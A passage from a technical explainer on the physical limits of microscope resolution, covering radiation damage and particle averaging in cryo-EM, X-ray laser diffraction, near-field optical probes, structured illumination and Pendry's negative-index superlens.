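At 20 Å, 94 per cent is still there, which is why coarse images of proteins were never hard to get.

A shorter exposure does less damage, but shot noise then hides the detail. The signal-to-noise ratio of a single image grows as the square root of the fluence N and shrinks as damage reduces the amplitude. At 3 Å it varies as √N exp(−5N/36), which peaks at N = 3.6 electrons/Å². At that fluence, a patch of the molecule 3 Å on a side receives about 32 electrons, with shot noise of 5.7, or 18 per cent. If the patch starts out 3 per cent brighter than its surroundings, a plausible figure for so little material,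 damage reduces the difference to 1.8 per cent, about a tenth of the noise.

Egerton and Nave (2026), in *Damage-limited resolution for X-ray and electron microscopy of organic specimens*, count a feature as detected only if its signal is at least three times the noise. By this standard, they calculate that an electron microscope with ideal optics can detect a single lump of protein in ice if it is at least 14 Å across. They calculate a minimum of 50 Å for a feature inside protein that differs from its surroundings by 10 per cent.

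### The argument of Breedlove and Trammell

In 1970 J. R. Breedlove and G. T. Trammell argued in *Science* that no one would ever image the individual atoms of a molecule with scattered radiation. Spence (2017), in *XFELs for structure and dynamics in biology*, summarizes their reasoning. They compared how often various kinds of radiation, over a range of energies, scatter usefully with how often they do damage. They concluded that the dose needed to see the atoms would always destroy the molecule, except possibly with neutrons or helium atoms, for which nobody had a bright source.

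Richard Henderson later made the comparison more exact by multiplying the ratio of damaging to useful events by the energy each damaging event deposits. *Outrunning damage* (Spence, 2017) gives the figures. For electrons, damaging events outnumber useful ones by three to one and each deposits 20 eV, so the total is 60 eV per useful event. For X-rays of 8,000 eV, the ratio is ten to one and each damaging event deposits nearly all the photon's energy, so the total is about 80,000 eV. By this measure, X-rays are more than a thousand times worse. In *The potential and limitations of neutrons, electrons and X-rays*, Henderson (1995) concluded that radiation damage makes it impossible to determine the atomic structure of a single large biological molecule with any of the three. Neutrons would fail even if the specimen's hydrogen and nitrogen were replaced with isotopes that absorb fewer neutrons.

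Experimenters can do little about the scattering ratios, but the argument also depends on getting all the information from one molecule. With thousands of identical molecules, they can give each a small exposure and combine the results. The argument also depends on starting with an unknown molecule, although biochemists usually know which atoms a protein contains and how they are bonded.

The limit also applies only if the measurement lasts long enough for the damage to take effect. Breedlove and Trammell acknowledged that X-rays might still work "if the observations are made sufficiently rapidly", within 10⁻¹³ seconds (100 femtoseconds). No X-ray source of the time could deliver a useful exposure that quickly, so biologists began by using many copies of the molecule.

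### Averaging over many copies

The method is called single-particle cryo-electron microscopy, or cryo-EM, where a "particle" is one copy of the molecule. The specimen must be frozen to survive in a vacuum, but ordinary ice crystals would spoil the image. Karuppasamy and colleagues put 3 microlitres of protein solution on a metal grid covered with a film full of holes 1.2 μm wide. They blotted away most of the liquid and plunged the grid into liquid ethane. The water froze too fast to crystallize and became a glass that held the protein molecules at all angles. Cold also slows the radicals. Patwardhan and colleagues cite measurements in which crystals of ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins, were about 1,000 times more sensitive to radiation at room temperature than at liquid-nitrogen temperature.

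The microscope then takes pictures at a total fluence of 30 to 60 electrons/Å², the typical range given by Shi and Huang (2022) in *Analysis and comparison of electron radiation damage assessments in Cryo-EM*. This is far more exposure than is best for fine detail, but the coarse outline has to be clear enough for the next steps. Software finds the molecules, which look like faint grey smudges, and cuts each one out of the image.

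Each smudge is a projection of the molecule, rather like a shadow, from an unknown direction. To find the direction, the software starts with a rough three-dimensional model, calculates how it would look from every side and picks the view that best matches the smudge. After doing this for all the smudges, it combines them into a better model and starts again, until the model stops improving. (With images this noisy, a careless alignment can produce a structure from noise alone.)

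Averaging n copies improves the signal-to-noise ratio by √n. In the example above, the ratio must rise from 0.1 to 3, which takes 30² = 900 copies. This agrees well with published estimates, though partly by luck, because the 3 per cent contrast was only a plausible guess. Patwardhan and colleagues cite calculations that a resolution of 3 Å would take around 1,000 images if the molecules were identical and rigid and the optics and detector were perfect. Their own theoretical curve gives 680.

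Real experiments need many more. Shi and Huang discuss a map of the enzyme β-galactosidase that reached 3.2 Å with 23,452 particles. Each particle contains four identical subunits, so the map averages about 94,000 copies of the subunit. Experiments need more partly because freezing ruins many of the molecules. In the thin film of liquid, they collect at the surface, where contact with air can unfold them. Patwardhan and colleagues say that some groups use 0.1 per cent or less of the particles they photograph, and that automated microscopes have made it easy to overlook the waste.

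The number of copies also rises steeply with resolution. It grows roughly as exp(B/2d²), where B now covers every source of blur in the experiment, including movement, the lens and the detector. Going from 3 Å to 2 Å therefore multiplies the number by

exp[(B/2)(1/2² − 1/3²)].

With a B of 25 Å², about the theoretical best, this is a factor of 6. With 100 Å² it is about 1,000, and with the 1,000 Å² of a well-known map from 2003, it would have been about 10³⁰. Collecting that much more data was impossible, so the researchers had to reduce the blur.

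### Direct detectors and atomic resolution

Much of the blur came from the specimen moving during the exposure. Bullough observed in *Imaging of protein molecules* that micrographs of unstained biological molecules never had the contrast that theory predicted, mainly because radiation damage, and possibly electric charge, made the specimen move. A photographic plate recorded the whole exposure as a single picture, so the movement smeared it. Until 1997, nobody had obtained a single-particle map with a resolution finer than 10 Å, and other biologists called researchers in the field "blobologists".

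Direct detectors, which came into wide use in the early 2010s, register electrons directly instead of converting them to light first. They lose less of the signal and are fast enough to record the exposure as a movie. Software can then align the frames before adding them, which removes most of the blur caused by movement. It can also take fine detail mainly from the early frames, before the beam has done much damage, and use the later ones for the overall shape.

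When Shi and Huang compared different choices of frames for three protein complexes, the best maps came from roughly the first 10 to 16 electrons/Å². Fewer than 3 gave too little signal. For one of the complexes, a rotavirus protein, including everything up to 100 electrons/Å² worsened the resolution from 2.6 to 2.9 Å. One might expect a larger loss from the damage formula, but the early frames still contribute their fine detail, and the coarse signal keeps improving as frames are added.

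In 2020 two groups reached atomic resolution with apoferritin, a hollow protein shell that normally stores iron. Takanori Nakane and colleagues obtained 1.22 Å, and Ka Man Yip and colleagues 1.25 Å. Neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 Å apart, so the maps showed them separately. Coma, a lens aberration, was one of the faults that mattered at this resolution. Nakane's group dealt with it in software, while Yip's microscope had a spherical aberration corrector (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2021, *Single-particle cryo-EM*).

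Apoferritin is a very favourable specimen because it is rigid, its 24 subunits are identical, and most of its mass lies far from its centre, which makes its orientation easy to find. In 2023 Saori Maki-Yonekura and colleagues slightly improved the resolution of its map, to just under 1.2 Å. A map of a bacterial ribosome at 1.55 Å, published the same year, was perhaps more useful to biologists, because a ribosome has no such symmetry. In early 2025 Patwardhan and colleagues expected cryo-EM to overtake X-ray crystallography that year as the main source of new molecular structures.

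All of this is consistent with Breedlove and Trammell's argument. Each molecule used to make an apoferritin map yielded only a small part of the information before the beam destroyed it, and nobody could have worked out the positions of the atoms from any one molecule.

### What averaging cannot recover

Averaging works only if the copies are alike. Xue and colleagues give antibodies, lipoproteins and proteins that are still folding as examples of molecules that take too many shapes. If a flexible arm points a different way in every copy, the arm is blurred in the average. Software can sort the images into groups of similar shape, but it needs enough copies of each shape.

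Some objects, such as a particular stretch of a cell, exist only once. For these, microscopists use tomography, which takes pictures of the same spot at different tilts. The total fluence across all the pictures can't exceed what that single object can withstand. Egerton and Nave compare their calculated limit with tomographic images of nuclear pores (the channels into the cell's nucleus), which had an estimated resolution of 85 Å. If a tomogram contains many copies of a rigid molecule, microscopists can cut them out and average them to improve the resolution.

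Small proteins are difficult for a different reason. They scatter too few electrons for the software to find their orientation, which it needs to combine the images. Patwardhan and colleagues fitted a curve to the best maps in the public database as of April 2024. It puts the attainable resolution at about 1.8 Å for a molecule of 500 kilodaltons (one kilodalton, or kDa, is about the mass of a thousand hydrogen atoms), 2.3 Å at 100 kDa and 3.4 Å at 50 kDa. At 23 kDa, the curve gives no attainable resolution. Very large complexes also yield lower resolution than medium-sized ones because they bend more. The curve summarizes what laboratories had achieved by then, so better microscopes could shift it.

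Averaging also cannot undo damage that happens the same way in every copy. Certain acidic side chains lose carbon dioxide before the exposure reaches one electron per square ångström, and atoms around metals are damaged even sooner. If every copy is missing the same group, averaging them produces a clear image of a molecule without it. Xue and colleagues describe a complex in which the cryo-EM map showed a broken bond between two sulphur atoms, although the bond was intact in a structure from an X-ray laser. Patwardhan and colleagues complain that most people who publish such maps do not mention the problem.

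### Getting more from each molecule

Of the measured ways to reduce the damage itself, cooling the specimen with liquid helium instead of liquid nitrogen has the largest effect. Patwardhan and colleagues report that disorder builds up 1.5 times more slowly at 13 K than at 80 K. In the worked example, B after 20 electrons/Å² would be 67 Å² instead of 100 Å². At 3 Å, 16 per cent of the amplitude would survive instead of 6 per cent, and at 2 Å, 1.6 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent. Earlier users of helium had been disappointed because their specimens charged up and drifted, and in a 2010 comparison, 100 K worked better for single particles. The newer experiments used gold supports with very small holes, which hold the ice still.

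A laser phase plate makes better use of the electrons but does not reduce the damage they do. Protein in ice absorbs hardly any electrons and only slightly delays their waves, which a detector cannot record directly. Microscopists usually defocus the lens slightly, which turns some of the delay into differences in brightness but weakens the finest detail. A phase plate shifts the scattered and unscattered waves by a quarter of a wavelength relative to each other, which makes the delay visible in a focused image. Most plates put material in or near the beam, where it charges up or scatters electrons needed for the image. The laser version replaces the material with light, trapped between two mirrors at an intensity above 120 gigawatts per square centimetre.

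Zhang and colleagues report an early map at 3.8 Å from 4,789 particles. The map was unremarkable, but it showed that the laser phase plate could run long enough to collect a dataset. Phase plates should help most with the contrast of coarse features, and so with finding the orientations of small proteins. The extra lenses the laser required also increased the chromatic aberration.

Correcting chromatic aberration could also let microscopes use electrons that lose energy in the specimen, which now add mostly background. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that these electrons still carry fine detail, and that a corrector combined with a laser phase plate and helium cooling could recover some of it. They expect the benefit to be largest for thick specimens such as slices of cells, where more electrons lose energy. Their argument is based on theory and on tests of the separate parts.

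Lowering the voltage is the cheapest proposal. Slower electrons scatter more strongly, which gives more signal but also does more damage. Xue and colleagues cite measurements in which useful scattering at 100 kV is about 2.0 times that at 300 kV and damage is about 1.6 times, so the same damage yields roughly a quarter more signal. Patwardhan and colleagues consider 100 kV close to the best voltage for more than 90 per cent of biological specimens. Egerton and Nave find little difference for thin specimens and prefer 300 kV for thick ones. The extra information alone would hardly justify a new microscope, but a 100 kV instrument also costs much less to build, so more laboratories could work on the wasteful freezing step.

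Zhang and colleagues also discuss multi-pass microscopy, which could match an ordinary microscope's signal-to-noise ratio with less damage to the specimen. Mirrors send each electron through the same specimen m times, and the delay adds up with each pass. With N/m² electrons instead of N, the signal is m × N/m² = N/m and the shot noise is √N/m. Their ratio is still √N, as in an ordinary microscope, but electrons pass through the specimen only N/m times in total instead of N. Simulations suggest that about ten passes per electron would be best, and would triple the signal-to-noise ratio for the same damage. Physicists have already done multi-pass microscopy with light. Zhang and colleagues thought the electron version was the furthest from practical use of the methods they reviewed, because nobody had made the high-voltage electron mirror it needs.

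### Doubts about pulsed beams and ptychography

Some manufacturers offer microscopes that deliver electrons in regular pulses, and a 2020 preprint reported hints that this reduces damage. Patwardhan and colleagues see no reason why it should. At the same average rate, most electrons arrive about as far apart in time as in an ordinary beam. The few that would have arrived close together in time in an ordinary beam usually strike points tens of thousands of ångströms apart, too far for one to affect the damage the other does.

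The timing of the electrons may matter somewhat. Karuppasamy and colleagues exposed a large earthworm blood protein to the same total fluence at different rates, from 1 to 50 electrons/Å² per second, and found that slower exposures did less harm. But their beam was continuous and they changed the average rate, so the result does not show that pulses help. Egerton and Nave still called the subject controversial in 2026.

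Patwardhan and colleagues are also sceptical about ptychography for proteins. They cite a calculation that it can extract at best half as much as ideal phase contrast, and note that experiments on proteins remain well behind conventional cryo-EM. Supporters of ptychography stress that it can transfer coarse and fine detail together, which a defocused lens does badly. That is an advantage over present microscopes, though a good phase plate would remove much of it.

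Scanning a small beam over a delicate specimen may have a further drawback. The Molecular Foundry (2025), a research centre at Berkeley, reported that damage in molecular crystals spreads far beyond the spot the beam hits, and that fine detail disappears over a wider area than coarse detail. In ptychography, where the spots overlap, the beam could therefore land on material it has already damaged. Patwardhan and colleagues leave the question open, and they are hardly neutral, because Henderson and Russo's laboratory helped to develop the conventional method, including the gold supports and the helium experiments.

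### Diffraction before destruction

X-ray free-electron lasers made it possible to test the exception that Breedlove and Trammell had allowed for fast observations. These machines send bunches of electrons through rows of magnets to produce extremely bright X-ray flashes. A flash may last 40 femtoseconds and contain 10¹¹ photons or more. The first one with X-ray wavelengths short enough to show atomic detail opened near Stanford in 2009.

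When an X-ray photon hits a carbon atom, it usually ejects an inner electron. A second electron follows about 11 femtoseconds later, and the two knock many others loose over the next 10 to 100 femtoseconds. The charged atoms repel each other, but they take time to move because they are thousands of times heavier than electrons. In a simulation that Spence describes, the atoms had moved less than 1 Å on average by the end of a 50-femtosecond pulse. The scattered X-rays leave the specimen before it explodes.

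Physicists first tested this in 2006 in Hamburg, using longer wavelengths on a pattern of stick figures and a star. Laser Focus World's *Single-shot x-ray diffraction aims at imaging macromolecules* reports that a single flash produced enough data to reconstruct the pattern, and a second flash showed that the first had destroyed it. For protein crystals, Spence puts the tolerable dose at about 30 million grays (joules per kilogram) with ordinary X-rays and cooling, and at an estimated 700 million with 70-femtosecond pulses. With these pulses, the crystals do not need to be frozen, so researchers can study proteins at room temperature while they react.

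Repulsion between electrons makes it hard to do the same thing with them, even though they do much less damage per useful event. Spence describes an accelerator that could put a million electrons into a 100-femtosecond pulse, spread over a spot half a millimetre wide. A virus 90 nm across would scatter less than one of them. Focusing the whole pulse onto the virus would give about 50,000 scattered electrons, if their repulsion allowed it. Manufacturers propose a much less demanding use of pulses for cryo-EM, in which the specimen still receives its dose slowly.

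X-ray lasers routinely show detail of 2 Å in protein crystals, which contain many copies of the molecule in a regular array. The waves from all the copies add up in certain directions, so a crystal of 10 × 10 × 10 molecules produces peaks a million times as intense as the signal from one molecule. Egerton and Nave point out that the crystal only concentrates the scattered X-rays and does not scatter a million times as many. Without a crystal, a few direct hits on single viruses have scattered X-rays to angles that correspond to about 5 Å, but in 2017 the three-dimensional images had a resolution of only about 100 Å, and it was hard to hit a virus with more than one flash in a hundred. In 2026, Egerton and Nave wrote that X-ray lasers had achieved atomic resolution with tiny crystals but still not with single particles such as viruses. Because each flash destroys its target, a three-dimensional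 image of a virus has to combine data from many copies, as in cryo-EM.

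## Near-field probes and structured illumination

Visible light is far gentler on a specimen than electrons or X-rays. It also carries chemical information, because its photons have about the same energies as electron jumps inside molecules, as Novotny and Stranick explain in *Near-Field Optical Microscopy and Spectroscopy with Pointed Probes* (2006). Physicists therefore looked for ways to get past Abbe's limit with visible light. In near-field microscopy, a probe picks up the light before it has left the specimen's surface. In structured illumination, the lens stays at its usual distance, but striped light replaces the even light that Abbe assumed. Both methods get past Abbe's limit but then meet a new one.

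### Waves that stay at the surface

Suppose that light of 500 nm falls straight onto a grating in air whose lines repeat every 50 nm. Abbe's formula puts the first diffraction order at an angle whose sine is λ/p = 500/50 = 10, where p is the period of the grating. No angle has a sine of 10, so no beam leaves at all. The light that carries the pattern is still there, though. A wave that repeats 1/p times per unit length along the surface and q times per unit length away from it must satisfy

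1/p² + q² = 1/λ².

When p is shorter than λ, q² is negative. The wave then has no crests and troughs in the outward direction. Its amplitude falls as exp(−z/L) with distance z from the surface, where

L = 1/(2π√(1/p² − 1/λ²)).

When light with a wavelength of 500 nm illuminates a pattern that repeats every 50 nm, the amplitude of the evanescent wave carrying that detail falls by a factor of e every 8 nm from the surface. At 50 nm, only 0.2 per cent of the amplitude remains.

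For detail much finer than the wavelength, the term 1/λ² hardly matters, so L is close to p/2π, or about a sixth of the period, almost regardless of the light's colour. A probe therefore has to come closer to the sample as the detail gets finer, to within about 1.6 nm for a period of 10 nm.

A small probe placed in the evanescent wave scatters some of it into ordinary light, which a distant lens can collect. The lens doesn't need to resolve anything, because the operator knows where the probe is. The probe can also be a tiny light source, held so close to the specimen that it illuminates only the patch next to it. In both cases, the microscope builds its image point by point as the probe moves across the surface.

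### From Synge's letter to working instruments

Edward Hutchinson Synge, a private scholar near Dublin, described a near-field microscope to Albert Einstein in a letter of 22 April 1928. He wanted to place a tiny particle on a quartz surface and light it from below, at an angle so shallow that the quartz would reflect all the light except what the particle scattered. A thin biological section would pass just above the particle while a photocell measured the light coming through. Synge wrote that the theoretical limit on resolution seemed to be "completely removed". Editors at the Einstein Papers Project think his letter was probably the first description of scanning in microscopy.

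Skulls in the Stars' *1928* (2024), a blog post about the exchange, translates Einstein's reply. Einstein accepted the principle but thought the arrangement useless, because a section close enough to the particle would also pick up the evanescent wave from the rest of the quartz, and the whole section would light up. He suggested using light from a tiny hole in an opaque screen instead. Synge's paper, submitted three weeks later, proposed a hole 10 nm wide, with the section a fraction of that distance away and moving in steps of 10 nm.

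Synge told Einstein that he had hardly ever looked through a microscope, and that an idea like his needed to "drop into the brain of an experimental genius". He never tried to build the instrument. In 1932 he gave up the hole, because bringing a section so close to a flat screen looked too hard, and proposed a small spot of light focused by a mirror instead. Hecht, Sick and colleagues (2000), in *Scanning near-field optical microscopy with aperture probes*, point out that this could not have worked. A focused spot consists of far-field light, so Abbe's limit applies to it. Synge may not have fully understood why his first idea was good.

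Other people reinvented the method several times. In 1972 E. A. Ash and G. Nicholls, at University College London, tested it with microwaves, whose long wavelength let them use parts of ordinary size. Florida State University's *Aperture Scanning of a Metal Line Grating* describes the experiment. Waves 3 cm long passed through a hole 1.5 mm across, and a grating of metal strips on glass moved beneath it. The screen around the hole also reflected microwaves, so Ash and Nicholls shook the grating at a fixed frequency and kept only the part of the signal that varied at that frequency. They could easily make out strips 0.5 mm wide and 0.5 mm apart. Microscopists usually quote this resolution as a sixtieth of the wavelength, based on the width of one strip, but it is a thirtieth by Abbe's measure, which is the grating's repeat distance.

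For light of 500 nm, the equivalent hole would be 25 nm across. Nobody could make one and hold it steady just above a specimen until the scanning tunnelling microscope appeared in 1981. That instrument moves a metal tip over a surface and measures the electric current between them, so it had to control the tip's position to a fraction of a nanometre. A year later, Dieter Pohl and his colleagues at the IBM laboratory in Switzerland where it was invented recorded the first optical scans finer than the diffraction limit, according to *From near-field optics to optical antennas* (Novotny, 2011). In 1984 they published a resolution of a twentieth of a wavelength. Aaron Lewis's group at Cornell University independently developed a similar instrument.

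By the 1990s, most laboratories used an optical fibre drawn or etched to a point. They rotated the fibre and coated it with aluminium vapour from slightly behind the tip, which left the very end bare. To keep the tip at the right height, they vibrated it sideways by a few nanometres and watched for the vibration to weaken, as it does within about 20 nm of a surface. Hecht and colleagues show why height control matters with images of a shallow glass grating, which become much coarser as the gap between tip and grating grows from a few nanometres to about 100 nm.

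In 1993 Eric Betzig and Robert Chichester used a fibre probe to make the first images of single fluorescent molecules on a surface. Researchers soon found, as Novotny notes, that an ordinary light microscope could also detect single molecules if they were far enough apart.

### Why the hole cannot shrink much

In principle, a smaller hole gives finer detail. But a hole much smaller than the wavelength lets through very little light. Hans Bethe worked out how little in 1944. The incoming wave makes the hole behave like a tiny antenna whose strength is proportional to a³, where a is the radius of the hole. An antenna's power goes as the square of its strength, so the power that comes out is proportional to a⁶/λ⁴. Dividing by the area of the hole, which is proportional to a², gives the transmission per unit area:

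T ∝ (a/λ)⁴.

Reducing a hole's diameter from 100 nm to 20 nm cuts the transmission per unit area by a factor of 5⁴ = 625. In a flat screen, the smaller hole also has 1/25 the area, so the total light falls by a factor of about 16,000.

A fibre probe loses most of its light before the light reaches the hole. Hecht and colleagues explain that once the glass core is narrower than about 160 nm, 488 nm light can no longer travel along it and decays exponentially. A typical pulled fibre with a 100 nm hole delivers between a millionth and a hundred-thousandth of the light sent into it. Much of the rest heats the aluminium, which fails at an input of about 10 milliwatts, so the specimen gets at most 100 nanowatts. Etching the fibre to a blunter point shortens the narrow part and raises transmission to about a thousandth, but it doesn't change the fourth-power law.

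Light also penetrates about 7 nm into the aluminium and leaks through the rim, so a 10 nm hole behaves roughly like one of 24 nm. For these reasons, most experiments in 2000 used holes of 80 to 100 nm. Holes below 40 or 50 nm often let through too little light to measure. In 2006, Novotny and Stranick doubted that aperture probes would ever reliably resolve details smaller than 50 nm without producing false detail.

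Near-field images can show false detail because the signal depends so strongly on the tip's height. Hecht and colleagues simulated a probe with a 50 nm opening passing over a glass cube 40 nm wide. When the tip kept a constant distance from the surface, it had to climb over the cube, and the strongest features in the image appeared well outside the cube's edges. These features came from the tip's movement, but an experimenter could easily have taken them for fine optical detail.

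### Scattering tips

With a solid metal tip, light doesn't have to pass through a hole. A laser lights the tip from outside, and the sharp end scatters the evanescent wave near it. The size of the end sets the resolution, and a metal point can be much smaller than a usable hole. But the laser also lights the rest of the tip and the specimen, and their scattered light swamps the signal.

Researchers separate the near-field signal from unwanted light by oscillating the tip up and down at a frequency f and recording only the part of the light that varies at 2f, 3f or higher multiples. If a signal fades with height over a distance L, and the tip moves by an amplitude A smaller than L, the signal's strength at the nth multiple is roughly proportional to (A/L)ⁿ. The unwanted light changes over a distance of about λ/2π, or 100 nm for red light. The strength of a near field that fades over 2 nm therefore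 increases relative to the unwanted light by a factor of 50 at the first multiple and 50³ = 125,000 at the third.

Instruments of this type routinely resolve 10 to 100 nm, and the best had reached 5 or 6 nm. *Scattering near-field optical microscopy at 1-nm resolution using ultralow tip oscillation amplitudes* (Shiotari, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) then reported a resolution of about 1 nm with red light of 633 nm. Ordinary instruments swing the tip by tens of nanometres, so it spends most of its time too far from the surface to sense the finest detail. Shiotari and colleagues mounted a silver tip on a stiff quartz tuning fork and reduced the swing to 1 nm. With a swing of 0.1 nm, the signal was lost in the noise. They worked at 8 K in a very high vacuum to keep the tip steady, and used a silver surface to help concentrate the light in the gap beneath the tip.

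Their specimen was a silver surface with patches of silicon one atom thick. At the first and second multiples, the patches hardly showed, except for a slight brightening where the tip rode a little lower. At the third and fourth, they were darker than the silver. Height differences alone would have made them brighter, so the darkening is good evidence that the image shows an optical property of the silicon. H. Kumar Wickramasinghe's group had made a similar claim of 1 nm in 1995, but it was harder to judge because researchers disagreed for years about what caused the contrast in such images.

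The figure of 1 nm may be too low. Shiotari and colleagues got it by fitting a smooth step to the boundary between silver and silicon, which gave a width of 1.06 nm. They call this the full width at half maximum, but in their formula it is a standard deviation, so the full width is about 2.5 nm, which is still only 1/250 of the wavelength.

None of this helps much with the inside of a cell. The evanescent wave from a 50 nm pattern buried 100 nm deep falls to four millionths of its original amplitude by the time it reaches the surface, and a better probe cannot recover it. In theory a lens with a negative refractive index could carry evanescent waves farther, but the practical gains have been small. Scanning is also slow. A square 10 μm on a side contains a million points 10 nm apart, and scanning them at a millisecond each takes 17 minutes. Shiotari and colleagues had to scan about 30 times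 more slowly than a scanning tunnelling microscope normally does.

The probe can also change what it measures. Novotny gives the example of a fluorescent molecule that goes dark because a metal tip absorbs its energy. A near-field image always records the probe and the specimen together, so researchers need to know a good deal about the probe to draw conclusions about the specimen. Lvovsky, Grace and colleagues (2026), in *Passive optical superresolution at the quantum limit*, note that few specimens are robust enough for near-field probing. Suitable specimens include semiconductors, metal nanostructures and single proteins in cell membranes. The gain in resolution is largest for infrared light, because its wavelength is long and the resolution still depends on the tip.

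### Striped light and moiré fringes

Structured illumination uses an ordinary lens and does not disturb the specimen. It relies on moiré fringes, the broad bands that appear when two layers of net curtain overlap and their fine threads drift in and out of line. Florida State University explains that these fringes appear whenever one fine pattern multiplies another. In a fluorescence microscope, the two patterns are the arrangement of the fluorophores and the light that falls on them. They multiply because each fluorophore's brightness is proportional to the light it receives.

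Take a specimen with stripes of spatial frequency f, and light it with stripes of frequency f₁. The fluorescence at position x is proportional to

(1 + cos 2πfx)(1 + cos 2πf₁x).

Multiplied out, this contains the two original patterns and two new ones,

½ cos 2π(f − f₁)x + ½ cos 2π(f + f₁)x.

The first of these is the moiré pattern. Suppose the specimen's stripes are 120 nm apart (8.3 per μm) and the light's are 200 nm apart (5 per μm). The oil lens from earlier, with an NA of 1.4, passes nothing above 5.6 per μm at a wavelength of 500 nm, so it cannot show the specimen's stripes. But the moiré fringes have a frequency of 8.3 − 5 = 3.3 per μm, a spacing of 300 nm, which the lens passes easily. Anyone who knows the light's pattern can work out the specimen's stripes from the fringes.

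The lens passes the fringes as long as f − f₁ is no more than 2NA/λ, so the finest detail the method can recover has a frequency of

f = 2NA/λ + f₁.

It would help to make f₁ as high as possible. However, the stripes come from light too. The microscope usually makes them by sending two beams through the same lens so that they cross in the specimen and interfere. The finest stripes appear when the beams come from opposite edges of the lens. This is Abbe's grating experiment in reverse, and it gives the same answer, f₁ = 2NA/λ. The total is

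f = 4NA/λ, or d = λ/(4NA).

For the example lens, the finest repeating detail it can resolve shrinks from 179 nm to 89 nm. The gain can be slightly more than twofold because the light that excites a fluorophore has a slightly shorter wavelength than the light it emits. Better lenses or software can't increase this roughly twofold gain, because diffraction limits the stripes as well as the image.

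Structured illumination also helps with detail within the old limit. In the same calculation, stripes 200 nm apart keep only 4 per cent of their contrast in an ordinary image through this lens. If they are lit with a matching 200 nm pattern, the whole set brightens and dims together as the pattern shifts, with half the contrast of the original stripes. This makes it easy to measure detail that a conventional microscope only just passes and that shot noise would often hide.

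### Gustafsson's experiment

W. Lukosz suggested in the 1960s that striped light could improve resolution. Rainer Heintzmann and Christoph Cremer put the idea into practice in 1999, and in 2000 Mats Gustafsson and a group led by J. T. Frohn independently built microscopes that reached twice the usual resolution.

In Gustafsson's method, the camera records the ordinary image and the two shifted patterns on top of one another. To separate them, he took three pictures, moving the stripes by a third of their spacing each time. The ordinary image stays the same when the stripes move, while the other two patterns shift by known amounts in opposite directions. This gives three equations for three unknowns. A computer solves them, moves the recovered detail back to its true spatial frequency and adds it to the ordinary image. Stripes reveal extra detail only in the direction across them, so he repeated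 the process with the stripes at three angles, taking nine pictures in all. In images of cells, protein fibres that ran together in the conventional microscope appeared separately.

Confocal microscopes, which were already common, also gain some resolution from uneven light. They scan a focused spot over the specimen and collect the fluorescence through a pinhole. In theory, a very small pinhole could extend the cutoff by a factor of two, but it blocks most of the light, and in practice the gain is a factor of 1.4 at best. Gustafsson's method uses all the light the lens collects.

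The first version improved detail only across the field of view. In a thick cell, light from above and below the plane of focus still blurred the picture. In *Three-Dimensional Resolution Doubling in Wide-Field Fluorescence Microscopy by Structured Illumination*, Gustafsson, Shao and colleagues (2008) used a pattern that also varied with depth, which doubled the resolution in all three dimensions and removed the out-of-focus light. Resolution is still worse in depth because it was much worse to begin with. According to *Structured illumination microscopy with extended axial resolution through mirrored illumination*, even the doubled depth resolution is coarser than the sideways resolution of an ordinary microscope.

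### Why biologists accept a factor of two

Structured illumination only doubles the resolution, a much smaller gain than a scattering tip gives, but it works well on living cells. A camera records the whole field of view at once, so nine pictures at 10 milliseconds each take about a tenth of a second, and biologists can film a cell as it moves. Nothing has to touch the cell, and the method works below its surface. Strong light bleaches fluorophores and eventually harms the cell, but the light here need not be much stronger than in an ordinary fluorescence microscope. Biologists can also use their existing labels.

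If something in the cell moves noticeably between the first picture and the ninth, the reconstruction equations become inconsistent and the software can produce stripes that are not in the cell. An error in the assumed position of the light pattern has the same effect. Very thick specimens are difficult to reconstruct because out-of-focus light adds shot noise to the faint moiré fringes.

The factor of two still depends on one of Abbe's assumptions, that the sample responds in proportion to the light. Gustafsson dropped this assumption in 2005 with saturated structured illumination, which uses light so strong that the fluorophores' emission no longer rises in proportion to it.

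## Superlenses: a theoretical escape with little practical gain

A near-field probe has to sit almost on the specimen because the evanescent wave fades so quickly. In 2000 the physicist John Pendry, of Imperial College London, argued that a flat slab of the right material would make the wave grow again. On the far side it would regain its original strength and form an image with all the specimen's detail, without any scanning. His theory has held up, and several groups have built lenses based on it, but so far most have shown detail little finer than a good oil lens can show with the same light.

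### A slab that restores evanescent waves

In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Victor Veselago worked out how light would behave in a material with a negative refractive index. A ray entering it at an angle would bend back to the side of the perpendicular it came from, so rays spreading out from a point would come together again. A flat slab could therefore act as a lens. A slab with an index of −1 and a thickness d would focus the light from a nearby point once inside the slab and again behind it, at a distance 2d from the source.

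A material's refractive index depends on how it responds to electric fields (its permittivity, ε) and magnetic fields (its permeability, μ). Veselago showed that the index is negative when ε and μ are both negative. No known natural material has this property, but in 2000 David Smith and his colleagues in San Diego produced it for microwaves with an array of copper rings and wires. Physicists call such an artificial structure a metamaterial.

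Veselago had considered only far-field light. Pendry (2000), in *Negative Refraction Makes a Perfect Lens*, extended the analysis to evanescent waves. An ordinary lens shifts the phases of waves so that they arrive in step at the focus. Evanescent waves lose amplitude, which a phase shift can't restore, so the lens would have to amplify them.

Pendry followed an evanescent wave as it entered the slab, reflected back and forth between the two faces and partly escaped at each reflection. If t and t′ are the transmission at the front and back faces, r is the reflection inside, and the wave decays by a factor of e over a distance L, the total transmission is

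T = t t′ exp(−d/L) / [1 − r² exp(−2d/L)].

As ε and μ approach −1, the wave sets off a resonance at each surface, and t, t′ and r all grow without limit. The 1 in the denominator then no longer matters, and t t′/r² approaches −1, which leaves

T = exp(d/L).

The slab therefore restores exactly the amplitude the wave loses in crossing a distance d of air. The sum over reflections does not strictly converge when r is large, but matching the fields at the two faces gives the same answer. Restoring the amplitude does not create energy, because a steady evanescent wave carries none away from the surface.

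For light, Pendry proposed a thin film of silver. Silver does not have a negative μ, but when all distances are much shorter than the wavelength, ε = −1 is enough for one polarization. Silver's ε is close to −1 at about 356 nm, in the near ultraviolet.

### The objections

Many physicists thought Pendry must have made a mistake. Burgess reported two of the objections in *Is There a Perfect Lens?*. Prashant Valanju and colleagues in Texas argued that negative refraction would violate causality and the finite speed of signals. Nicolás García and Manuel Nieto-Vesperinas in Madrid argued that the amplified fields would hold infinite energy, and that even slight absorption would make the amplification collapse.

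In *Limitations on Sub-Diffraction Imaging with a Negative Refractive Index Slab* (2001), Smith, Schurig and colleagues answered the first objection by calculating how the fields in the slab develop after the source switches on. The fields take time to build up, and the finest details take longest, so no effect precedes its cause. In a slab without absorption, the perfect image of a point would never finish forming.

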